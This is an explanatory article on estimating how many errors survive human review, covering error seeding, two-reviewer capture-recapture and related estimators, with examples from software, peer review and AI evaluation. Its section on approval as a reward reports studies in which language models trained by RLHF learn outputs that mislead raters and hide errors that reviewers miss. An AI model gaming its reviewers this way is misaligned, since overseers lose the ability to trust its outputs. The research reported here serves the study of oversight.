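# Estimating the rate of undetected errors in outputs that passed human review

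## What is an undetected error, and why is its rate hard to know?

An undetected error is a mistake that remains in work after someone has checked it. Software companies, auditors, hospitals and developers of AI systems rely on people to review work before anyone uses it, and some of what those people approve is still wrong. Reviewers can count only the errors they find, so the number they missed has to be estimated. The methods for doing this come from fields as different as factory inspection and wildlife counting.

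*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers on 250 questions about long passages, each with two possible answers. A language model (a program that generates text) picked an answer and argued for it, and a reviewer with the passage at hand had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers could count the wrong answers that reviewers approved because groups of three to five people had already settled each question without a time limit. Reviewers approved 41.0% of the wrong answers in one experiment and 46.7% in another. Random guessing would have approved about half. Both figures cover only questions that this model and a later, further-trained version of it got wrong, so they may over-represent harder questions.

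### The terms

An accepted output is a piece of work that reviewers examined and approved, such as an answer, a program, a label or a scan reading. A missed error is an error in an accepted output that no reviewer reported. The residual error rate is the share of accepted outputs that contain at least one missed error. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) measured such a rate in a small sample of 100 labels describing AI conference papers, all of which had passed human quality assurance. The paper redid the labels with help from a language model and judged 26% of the approved ones wrong. Automatic labelling showed similar confusions, so the 26% is only as reliable as the relabelling.

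That 26% is a share of approved work, whereas the 41.0% above is a share of wrong work. Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer reports, so the reviewers in the question-answering experiments had a recall of 59.0% and 53.3% on the questions counted. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, so false alarms lower it.

Detection probability is the chance that a given reviewer reports a given error when it is present. It depends on the error as much as on the reviewer. In June 2026 the First Proof project, which tests AI systems on unpublished mathematics research problems, had specialist referees grade AI-written proofs. One proof used a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as though it held everywhere. All three referees recommended rejection, but *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) remarks that a non-expert would have had trouble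 isolating the fault.

The share of errors that go undetected also depends on how long reviewers check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding a given error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%. In this model, a reviewer who keeps checking eventually finds every error. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which people judging machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors although they had unlimited time. They may not have used that time, but more time doesn't help a reviewer who reads the faulty sentence and sees nothing wrong with it.

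### From recall to the residual error rate

Simple counting connects recall to the residual error rate. Take a batch of outputs, and call the share that contain an error before review the prevalence. Reviewers reject some of the batch and accept the rest. The wrong outputs that get through are the prevalence times the share of wrong outputs that reviewers fail to reject, which is 1 − recall. Dividing by the share of the batch that reviewers accept gives

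residual error rate = prevalence × (1 − recall) / (1 − share rejected).

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove this identity for AI answers. In their setting, an automatic score selects a fraction of answers for review, and the formula gives the error rate among the answers released without review. The same arithmetic applies when outputs are divided into rejected and accepted work, provided that recall counts outputs rather than individual errors.

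Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80 of them and raise no false alarms. They reject 8% of the batch and accept 920 outputs, 20 of them wrong. The residual error rate is 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. (Lijo's escaped-defect rate for the same batch would be 2.0%, because in that model the worker repairs faulty drafts instead of discarding them, so all 1,000 outputs are delivered.) If reviewers still catch 80 wrong outputs but half of their rejections are false alarms, they reject 160 outputs and accept 840, 20 of them wrong, and the rate rises to 2.4%. If instead recall drops to 0.5, with no false alarms, 50 of the 950 accepted outputs are wrong and the rate more than doubles, to 5.3%. Poor precision wastes good work and reviewers' time, but the residual error rate depends mostly on prevalence and recall.

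Gulati and Wunder use the identity to warn that a report quoting both recall and the residual rate presents the same evidence twice, because each determines the other once prevalence and the share rejected are fixed. They could count prevalence and recall because their answers came from mathematics benchmarks with known solutions, an advantage most reviewers lack.

### Three quantities that people confuse

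The residual error rate is the share of passed outputs that contain at least one error, however many errors each contains. Suppose the 20 wrong outputs in the example contain 60 missed errors. An engineer repairing the batch needs to know the number of errors, but a manager deciding how many outputs to recall needs the number of wrong outputs. The relation between the two numbers depends on how errors cluster. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) uses the mean number of defects per item and assumes that defects fall at random (a Poisson distribution). Under that assumption, a mean of m missed errors per output leaves a share 1 − e^(−m) of outputs with at least one. If the same 60 errors were scattered this way over 920 outputs, about 58 outputs would be wrong, and the residual error rate would be 6.3% instead of 2.2%.

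The chance that a user encounters an error is also a separate quantity, and it depends on which outputs they use. Someone who draws ten outputs at random from the accepted 920 has about a 20% chance of getting at least one of the 20 wrong ones. If all users rely on the same few outputs, the chance could be close to zero or close to one, depending on whether those outputs are wrong. A user may also have a wrong output and never encounter its error. For example, a program may fail only on unusual inputs, which reviewers tend not to try. In a pilot study for the programming half of their experiment, Wen and colleagues found that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark's own test suites averaged 34.

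All three figures depend on how an error is defined. Lijo counts as a defect whatever the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a made-up citation. That is practical, but owners differ in what they would send back. The First Proof referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The editors told referees who were unsure whether a mathematical gap was minor or major to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. Of 39 graded solutions, 17 received one of the top two grades, which count as a pass. At least 11 of the 17 needed minor revisions, often for missing or wrong citations. So if anything a referee wanted changed counts as an error, at least 65% of the accepted solutions had one. If only gaps that call for a fresh review count, the share was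 zero by the same referees' verdicts.

Whether a given rate is acceptable also depends on how severe the errors are. In one of Lijo's examples, an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. The tool saves time overall only if each extra defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. A wrong colour on a slide will not take that long, but a wrong figure in a board memo easily might.

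### The cell that nobody observes

The batch of 1,000 fits in a two-by-two table.

| | Reviewers reported an error | Reviewers reported nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error present | 80 | 20 (unobserved) | 100 |
| No error present | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The review record holds the bottom row. If someone confirms each report, it holds the left-hand column as well. What it lacks is the split of the 920 into 20 and 900. Only one number is missing, since either entry gives the other, but recall, prevalence and the residual error rate all depend on it. Very different batches could have produced the same record of 80 confirmed errors and 920 approvals:

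| Wrong outputs in the batch | Recall | Wrong outputs accepted | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 160 | 0.50 | 80 | 8.7% |
| 400 | 0.20 | 320 | 34.8% |

A careful reviewer checking good material can report as many errors as a careless reviewer checking bad material. Gadrich and Katriel state this formally for a single inspector who catches each defect with probability p. If items have λ defects on average, the inspector's counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean λp, and only that product can be estimated from them. For example, an average of four reported defects per item fits ten actual defects with a detection probability of 0.4 as well as it fits five with a probability of 0.8. Inspecting a million more items would make the estimate of λp more precise but would not separate λ from p.

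Some missed errors surface later. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten AI-written attempts at the first set of First Proof problems. The company at first believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Such discoveries reveal some of the errors that review missed, but only in work that people keep examining.

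Errors of omission are even harder to detect. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, distinguishes a fabricated citation, which a reviewer can look up, from a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the research. It also argues that recall and precision suit a search through a fixed set of documents, where the total is known, and that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document because it is a single piece of writing and not a sample. This is right about a single document, since a lawyer cannot tell from a residual error rate of 2% whether a particular brief is sound. But it goes too far if it means that nobody can estimate a rate for a thousand briefs from the same tool. Reviewers could do that by drawing fifty at random and redoing the research for each, if they could afford it.

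### When approval becomes a reward

Missed errors also affect AI development, where human judgements serve as training material. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how the method, known as RLHF, usually works. A language model first learns to imitate answers written by people. People then compare pairs of the model's outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each output so that the gap between two scores predicts which output people would choose. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

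An error lowers the scores of similar outputs only if raters notice it, and training rewards an overlooked error that makes the answer look better. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that models may learn to produce outputs that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically fail to notice. The residual error rate can therefore change during training even when the reviewers and their instructions stay the same.

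*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines what can be learned from training records when an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, replaces the human rater. Every response that passes earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted wrong one. The average alone is not enough to separate the two probabilities. The paper then compares a case where every accepted response is correct with a case where some are wrong but the check returns the same verdicts. Training runs the same way in both cases and the logs have the same distribution, so any alarm computed from those logs must go off equally often whether or not there are errors to find.

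The proof assumes that the check never rejects a correct response and that the logs contain no other information about correctness. It also assumes the worst case, in which any accepted response could be wrong. A person who knows the subject could quickly rule out most of those possibilities, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the logs. Every method of estimating missed errors needs either outside information of this kind or an assumption in its place.

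Five methods are in common use. Planting known errors means adding a known number of mistakes and assuming that reviewers catch them about as often as real ones. Capture-recapture adds a second reviewer and estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between the two reviewers' finds. In its basic form, it requires that the reviewers work independently. A discovery curve uses the order in which errors were found and assumes that the slowdown in new finds follows a known shape. In re-grading, experts with better judgement check a sample of accepted outputs, and their verdict is treated as the truth. Critique models are language models trained or prompted to point out errors. They may flag errors that people overlook, but someone still has to check which of the flagged errors are real.

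## What do planted errors reveal about the ones reviewers miss?

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested planting known errors in software, a method programmers came to call error seeding. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a Polytechnic Institute of New York report published by the US Air Force, traces the idea to censuses of animals and fish. Biologists catch some animals, tag them, release them, and count how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. Mills's method instead adds known errors to those already in the software.

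### Mills's estimate

Suppose someone plants S errors, and reviewers find s of them along with n real errors. Their recall on the planted errors is s/S. If they find real errors equally often, n is the same fraction of N, the total number of real errors:

n / N = s / S, so N = nS / s.

If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, their recall is 0.80. If they also find 60 real errors, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, which leaves 15 missed. Someone has to confirm first that the 60 are real errors, because counting false alarms would inflate the estimate.

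The same arithmetic estimates the unobserved cell for the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, where reviewers reported 80 wrong outputs and approved 920. If they also catch 40 of 50 extra outputs that contain planted errors, the estimate is 80 × 50 / 40 = 100 wrong outputs in the batch. Twenty of those are among the 920 approved, so the residual error rate is about 2.2%.

These figures are less exact than they look. Reviewers with a true recall of 0.80 could easily have found 37 or 43 of the 50 planted errors, and the estimated total would then have been 81 or 70. The Polytechnic Institute of New York report treats the errors found as a random draw from all the errors present, planted and real, and calculates which totals are compatible with the number of planted errors in the draw. In the example, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65 to 93 real errors, so between 5 and 33 missed.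 With ten times as many of everything, the estimate is 150 missed errors, with an interval of 111 to 197. Small trials are much less precise. In one of the report's examples, a debugger working with 25 marked errors finds 25 errors, only 4 of them marked. The estimated total is 156, but the 90% interval runs from 88 to 328.

Mills also worked out what testers can conclude when they find every planted error. A software testing guide from the US National Bureau of Standards gives his formula. If testers find all S planted errors and no more than E real ones, their confidence that the program had at most E real errors is S / (S + E + 1). Testers who find all 99 planted errors and no real ones can therefore be 99% confident that there were no real ones. If the program did contain one real error, as hard to find as the others, they would find all 99 planted errors before it only if it came last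 in a random order of 100, which has a 1% chance. In a smaller trial, finding all 9 planted errors gives only 45% confidence that there were at most 10 real ones.

### When planted errors are easier or harder to find

All of this assumes that reviewers find planted and real errors equally often. The counts can't confirm this assumption, because they don't show how many real errors there were.

Suppose that reviewers find planted errors at twice the rate of real ones, meaning that a real error takes twice as long to find on average. In Lijo's search model, the time needed to find 80% of the planted errors is enough to find only 55% of the real ones. The same 60 real finds then point to a different total:

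| Reviewers find planted errors at | Recall on real errors | Real errors in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| twice the rate of real ones | 0.55 | 109 | 49 |
| the same rate | 0.80 | 75 | 15 |
| half the rate | 0.96 | about 62 | 2 or 3 |

Someone who wrongly assumes that reviewers catch planted and real errors at equal rates will report 15 missed errors in all three cases. If "twice as easy" means twice the detection probability by the end of the review, that estimate is even further off, because recall on real errors is 0.40, the total is 150 and reviewers have missed 90.

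Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) simulated the effect of wrongly assuming that testers find planted and real faults at the same rate. They ran 2,000 trials for each of several cases, using a program with 400 real faults. When testers found planted faults at twice the rate of real ones and stopped after finding half of the planted faults, the estimate of real faults averaged 238. When they found real faults at 1.5 times the rate of planted ones, it averaged 525. Continuing until testers had found 90% of the planted faults brought the averages closer to the truth, to 304 and 431, but also narrowed the confidence intervals. When planted faults were easier to find, the nominal 95% interval contained the true figure in 2% of the shorter trials and in practically none of the longer ones.

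Yip and colleagues also tried to estimate the ratio between the two rates from the same test data. If testers stopped after finding half of the planted faults, the equations had no usable solution in about 44% of the simulations. The method worked acceptably only after a much longer search, so they advise getting the ratio from outside information or making planted faults as similar to real ones as possible.

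The number of errors worth planting depends on how far the search has gone. *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) assumes that all faults are equally likely to be found and that each takes the same effort to find. Under these assumptions, planting a few faults makes the estimate far more precise when testers have found only a small share of the faults. Once they have found and removed about two thirds, planting no longer helps, because the extra precision is worth no more than the effort of finding the planted faults. However, in simulations by Yip and colleagues, a wrong assumption about detection rates does the most damage early in the search.

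### How alike are planted and real errors?

An early experiment planted 408 single errors in 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. It measured how hard each error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before the error made it fail. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports that both planted and real errors ranged widely in difficulty, and cites this as support for the view that the two kinds are about equally hard to find. The support is fairly weak, since two groups can both range widely and still have different averages. In the experiment, a planted error also occasionally corrected a real one.

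Variation in difficulty doesn't by itself bias Mills's estimate, as long as the planted errors have the same mix of easy and hard ones as the real errors. The Polytechnic Institute of New York report gives an example with 1,900 real errors: 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. Someone plants 100 errors in the same proportions. The debugger finds 40% of the easy errors, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, for a total of 551 real errors and 29 planted ones. The estimate is 551 × 100 / 29 = 1,900, which is correct even though the debugger found no hard errors, real or planted. If all 100 planted errors had been easy, the debugger would have found 40 of them and the estimate would have been about 1,380. It is hard to know the right proportions in advance, because nobody has seen the hard errors yet.

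People who plant errors by hand may make them too hard to detect. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared faults in eight C programs with mutants, which are copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a swapped operator or a deleted statement. They ran 5,000 random sets of 100 tests on each program. One program, written for the European Space Agency, had 38 real faults. The tests detected an average of 77% of these faults and 75% of the mutants. In the other seven programs, engineers had planted the faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. The tests detected 63% to 93% of those faults, depending on the program, and considerably more of the mutants, 90% to 99%.

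Andrews and colleagues concluded that the hand-planted faults were harder to detect than real ones. This may be because the engineers had discarded about 38% of their candidate faults, which 350 or more test cases had detected. Anyone who used the remaining faults in Mills's formula would overestimate the number of real errors. A weakness of this comparison is that only the space program had real faults, and it was more than ten times as long as any of the others.

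Mutants can also be too easy to catch, at least for a reviewer who reads the code instead of running it. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review descriptions of computer chip circuits. Each of 42 designs had one version with a mutation and another with a real bug that a code-writing model had produced by accident. In total, the reviewers missed 9 of 504 mutants and 28 of 504 real bugs. From the 476 real bugs they caught, Mills's formula would estimate a total of 476 × 504 / 495, or about 485. When recall is high, a small error in the estimated total can be a large error in the number missed. Here the estimate is only 4% below the true total of 504, but it implies 9 missed bugs when there were 28.

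Mahmud suggests that a mutation changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is part of code generated to look right. This would explain why mutants resembled real faults in the space program but not here, since a test runs the code regardless of how plausible it looks. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the explanation is tentative. In any case, whether planted errors are representative depends on how the work is checked.

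Mahmud's work also shows two ways to miscount. Six of the original 120 "buggy" circuits were correct and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs reviewers had apparently missed. Reviewers can also flag a faulty circuit for the wrong reason. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy circuits but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. It also flagged 41% of the correct ones. A reviewer who objects to almost everything will flag most planted errors, so a planted error should count as caught only if the reviewer identifies the error itself.

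AI developers also need realistic bugs to train models that repair code or, like OpenAI's CriticGPT, criticize it. *SWE-Synth* (2025) asked 11 people with Python experience to tell its artificial bugs from real ones, and they were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trained models to reverse real bug fixes, putting back the original kind of mistake, and found that this produced more realistic bugs than asking a model to break working code. But bugs that look real aren't necessarily as hard to find as real ones. Showing people a bug and asking where it came from doesn't test this, because they don't have to find it.

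*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) trained its fault-writing models on 5,007 bugs that Python developers had left in finished software. These examples are useful because they are real missed errors, but they could be too hard to catch for Mills's estimate. Planted errors should resemble all the errors present before review, including the obvious ones that reviewers catch. If planted errors resemble only the ones reviewers miss, measured recall will be too low and the estimated total too high.

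### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on errors planted in research papers, and difficulty was again a problem. Litvak listed 62 types of error found in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims, and planted ten errors in each of ten published papers. The AI systems caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information instead of adding mistakes. On the final set of 100 errors, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

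All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the study plan made in advance) and a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but would have to know what should be there, as with a precedent missing from a legal draft. The result shows that the systems can overlook this type of error, whether or not the planted errors were as hard to find as real ones and however common the type turns out to be.

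The figure of 71% is harder to use. Litvak adjusted the errors until they were difficult enough to separate the systems, so the recall partly depends on the difficulty Litvak settled on. The benchmark also spread its errors evenly across types, and nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. A system that catches 80% of inserted mistakes and 20% of deletions would have a recall of 74% if a tenth of all errors were deletions, but 50% if half of them were.

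Litvak didn't measure false alarms either. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in its best run, and Reviewer3 made 125. Some of the comments probably identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked which. Mills's formula needs n, the number of confirmed real errors found, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how many real errors the papers contained. The 71 is also slightly uncertain, because a language model matched the comments to the planted errors and Litvak only spot-checked the results.

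Litvak proposes estimating how common each type of error is from the share of planted errors that systems catch. If systems catch only 10% of the planted errors of some type, the estimate for real papers is ten times the number of errors of that type that the systems report. This is Mills's estimate applied to one type at a time, and Litvak acknowledges that it fails for types that no system catches. The formula would then divide by zero, and finding no errors of that type in real papers could mean that there are none or that there are hundreds.

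### Planting errors in live work

People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so some organizations plant known cases in everyday work. Companies that pay people to label data often mix in hidden test questions with known answers and use each annotator's score to judge the rest of that person's labels. To test someone who reviews labels, they can insert a label they know to be wrong. The scores are likely to be too high, because test questions need undisputed answers and their writers therefore tend to leave out the ambiguous items that people most often get wrong.

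Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and after the screener responds, it reveals that the threat was artificial. Managers learn how often screeners catch these pictures during ordinary shifts. But the pictures cover only the threats that someone thought to include, and screeners may learn to recognize pictures they have seen before.

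Planting errors in live work, unlike using a benchmark, risks leaving some of them in the final output. Someone has to track every planted error and remove the ones that reviewers miss before anyone relies on the work.

It can also change how well people search. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues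 (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of cases with a target well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which rarer targets led to fewer correct detections, fewer false alarms and quicker decisions that nothing was there. People also looked at fewer of the objects in each image. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct outputs in a row may well behave the same way, although these experiments used pictures, not programs or written answers.

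Planting errors makes errors more common, so it might improve detection as well as measure it, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to increase the detection of rare targets. Only one succeeded, using short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen each case.

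If planting does make reviewers more alert, Mills's estimate can still be right for the batch that contains the planted errors, because reviewers are then more alert to the real ones too. But the same recall figure would be too high for ordinary work. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of errors in a month of heavy planting and, as in the baggage task, miss errors four times as often without planting. Of 100 real errors, they would miss 10 in the test month and 40 in an ordinary month.

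Planting errors continuously avoids this problem because reviewers then always work under test conditions. Otherwise, the planted errors have to be sparse. If 1% of outputs contain a real error, planting 50 more in a batch of 1,000 raises the share with an error to about 6%. Spreading the 50 over 10,000 outputs raises it only to about 1.5%, but reviewers must then check ten times as many outputs to get an equally precise estimate of recall.

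## How does the overlap between two reviewers give an estimate?

In 1976 the mathematician George Pólya published a note on estimating how many misprints remain in a text after two people have proofread it. His method uses the errors that one proofreader finds to test the other, so nobody has to plant artificial errors that resemble real ones.

### Pólya's two proofreaders

Suppose a text contains N errors. The first proofreader finds any given error with probability p, and the second with probability q. The first should then find about a = pN errors and the second about b = qN. If they work independently, each error has a probability of pq of appearing on both lists, so the lists should have about c = pqN errors in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third removes the unknown probabilities:

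ab / c = (pN × qN) / (pqN) = N.

If the proofreaders find a = 30 and b = 24 errors, with c = 18 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, which leaves 4 missed. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* derives a formula for the number missed, (a − c)(b − c) / c, which here is 12 × 6 / 18 = 4.

The first proofreader found 18 of the 24 errors on the second's list, or 75%. If the first also found 75% of all the errors, then the 30 errors on the first's list are 75% of the total, so the total is 40. By the same reasoning, the second proofreader's recall (the share of all the errors that the second found) is 18/30, or 60%.

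The method can count wrong outputs instead of individual errors. If two reviewers check 1,000 outputs and correctly reject 30 and 24 of them, including 18 that both reject, 964 outputs pass both reviews. An estimated 4 of those are wrong, so the residual error rate is about 0.4%.

Biologists used the formula long before Pólya. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who estimated the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark in 1896, and to Lincoln, who arrived at it independently in 1930 while counting waterfowl, so it is usually called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Demographers use it to estimate births and deaths from two incomplete sets of records. According to Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Basin proposed in 1973 that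 the first tester's finds could replace Mills's planted errors in software.

### Small samples and intervals

The formula breaks down when the reviewers have no errors in common, because it divides by zero. In 1951 Chapman proposed a correction for small samples that always gives an answer:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1.

In the example this is 31 × 25 / 19 − 1 = 39.8, or 3.8 missed errors. The usual estimate of its variance is

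(a + 1)(b + 1)(a − c)(b − c) / [(c + 1)² (c + 2)],

which comes to 7.7, a standard deviation of 2.8. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations gives a 95% interval of about 34 to 45 errors. The reviewers have already found 36, so the interval is really 36 to 45, with between 0 and 9 missed.

Webster and Kemp argue that Chapman's estimate is often too low. The true total can't be below 36 but could be well above 40, and an interval that extends equally far above and below the estimate doesn't reflect this. They instead calculate the probability of every possible total. If all totals are equally likely beforehand and nothing is known about the reviewers' skill, their method gives an average of 5 missed errors in the example, with a 95% range of 0 to 14. The two methods differ most when the overlap is small or when one reviewer finds far more errors than the other. Chapman's formula also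 gives zero missed errors whenever one reviewer's list contains everything on the other's, even if the shorter list has only two errors.

The estimate is more reliable when there are more errors. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2026) proves that, with independent proofreaders, the chance of being off by more than any given percentage approaches zero as the number of errors grows. The proof's bound is very cautious. For proofreaders who catch 75% and 60% of errors on average, it guarantees a 95% chance of being within 10% of the true value only if the text has about 53,000 errors, while a standard approximation to the variance suggests that about 85 would be enough.

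### What has to be true

All these intervals allow only for chance. They also depend on five assumptions, and larger samples do nothing to correct a false one.

Both reviewers have to check the same version of the work, so that the set of errors stays fixed. If an editor corrects the errors the first reviewer found before the second reviewer starts, the two lists can't overlap, and the estimate becomes huge or undefined.

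The estimate requires someone to decide correctly which reports describe the same error. One reviewer may write that a conclusion doesn't follow and another that the sample is too small, and both may mean the same flaw. In the inspections that Briand and colleagues analysed, one defect could show up in several places in a document, so two people went through the reviewers' lists to remove duplicates.

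**Every reported error must be real.** The table shows how mistakes in matching or confirming reports change the estimate in the example, where the true total is 40.

| Mistake | First list | Second list | In common | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 4 |
| Three matches overlooked | 30 | 24 | 15 | 48 | 9 |
| Three pairs of different errors matched | 30 | 24 | 21 | 34.3 | 1.3 |
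| Five false reports each, all different | 35 | 29 | 18 | 56.4 | 10.4 |
| The same five false reports from both | 35 | 29 | 23 | 44.1 | 3.1 |

Failing to notice that two reports describe the same error makes the reviewers appear to agree less than they do, which raises the estimate of missed errors. False reports made by only one reviewer have the same effect. False reports made by both reviewers lower the estimate, because they make the reviewers seem to catch a larger share of the errors. These shared false reports may also be harder to remove, since a third person could make the same misjudgement.

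The estimate assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first found it. Reviewers who confer will find more of the same errors, so the estimate will be too low. If they specialize in different types of error, they will find fewer of the same ones, and the estimate will be too high. Reviewers who never confer can still miss the same errors because they share training or blind spots.

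The two reviewers can differ in skill, but each must be as likely to find one error as another. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated what happens when some errors are harder to find. They gave each document 30 defects and ran 1,000 inspections under each of 48 conditions. In one condition, both inspectors had a 72% chance of finding any defect, and the median estimate from Chapman's formula was exactly right. In another, each inspector had only an 8% chance of finding 20 of the 30 defects, and the median estimate was 14 defects, 53% too low. Pairs of inspectors found about 12 defects on average in that condition, so an estimate of 14 implied that they had missed about 2 when they had missed about 18.

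This happened because both inspectors found most of the easy defects. Their lists overlapped heavily, which made their recall look high, but the overlap revealed almost nothing about the hard defects. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, gave a similar warning about a model in which a reader is equally likely to catch every misprint.

### More than two reviewers

With more than two reviewers, some of these assumptions can be dropped. Methods from biology let detection probability vary between reviewers, between errors, or both. They still require independent reviewers, correct matching and confirmed errors.

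If only the reviewers differ, the calculation extends the one for two proofreaders. Suppose reviewers find n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, and D different errors in total. The share of errors that everyone misses should equal the product of the individual miss rates:

1 − D/N = (1 − n₁/N)(1 − n₂/N)(1 − n₃/N)…

The estimate is the value of N that solves this equation. For the two proofreaders, the solution is N = 40, because 1 − 36/40 and 0.25 × 0.40 both equal 0.10. The solution is approximately the maximum likelihood estimate, the total that would make the observed finds most probable.

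If the errors differ in difficulty but the reviewers are equally skilled, the estimate depends on how many reviewers found each error. Suppose five reviewers find 36 different errors, of which 12 were found by only one reviewer and 8 by exactly two.

The jackknife, which Burnham and Overton developed for animal populations, asks how many errors would disappear if one reviewer had not taken part. Each of the 12 errors on a single list would disappear if that particular reviewer were absent, so leaving out one of the five loses 12/5 = 2.4 errors on average. Four reviewers would therefore have found about 33.6 errors, and five found 36. The method assumes that the number still missing is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers. For k reviewers and f₁ errors on exactly one list, this gives

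N = D + f₁ (k − 1) / k,

or 36 + 12 × 4/5 = 45.6. More elaborate versions also use the numbers of errors found twice, three times and so on, and a statistical test chooses among them. The weakness is the assumption about how quickly additional reviewers reduce the number missing. If some errors are almost impossible to see, adding reviewers will reduce it much more slowly.

Chao's estimator makes no such assumption, but it aims only for a lower bound. Suppose k reviewers each have probability pᵢ of finding error i. The expected number of errors that nobody finds, f₀, is the sum of (1 − pᵢ)^k over all errors. The expected number found exactly once, f₁, is the sum of k pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(k−1), and the expected number found exactly twice, f₂, is the sum of [k(k − 1)/2] pᵢ² (1 − pᵢ)^(k−2). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products cannot exceed the product of the two sums of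 squares. Applied to these three sums, it gives

f₀ ≥ [(k − 1)/k] × f₁² / (2f₂).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 144/16 = 7.2, so the estimated total is at least 43.2. The two sides are equal only when all errors are equally easy to find.

The bound can be far below the truth, as an extreme case shows. If each of five reviewers has a 1% chance of finding a certain type of error, they will miss about 95 of every 100 such errors and find nearly all the other 5 only once. Those 5 would raise the estimate, but by far less than 95. Because the counts contain so little evidence about very hard errors, they can give only a minimum for the total number of errors.

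The bound applies to average counts, so a single estimate can exceed the true total by chance. A common version also leaves out the factor (k − 1)/k. The omission hardly matters with many reviewers, but with two it doubles the estimated number missed. This version was typically 30% too high in the condition of El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations where all defects were equally hard to find and both inspectors were equally good. False reports also inflate the estimate sharply because they tend to appear on only one list. Five of them would raise f₁ in the example from 12 to 17 and double the estimated number missed, from 7.2 to 14.5.

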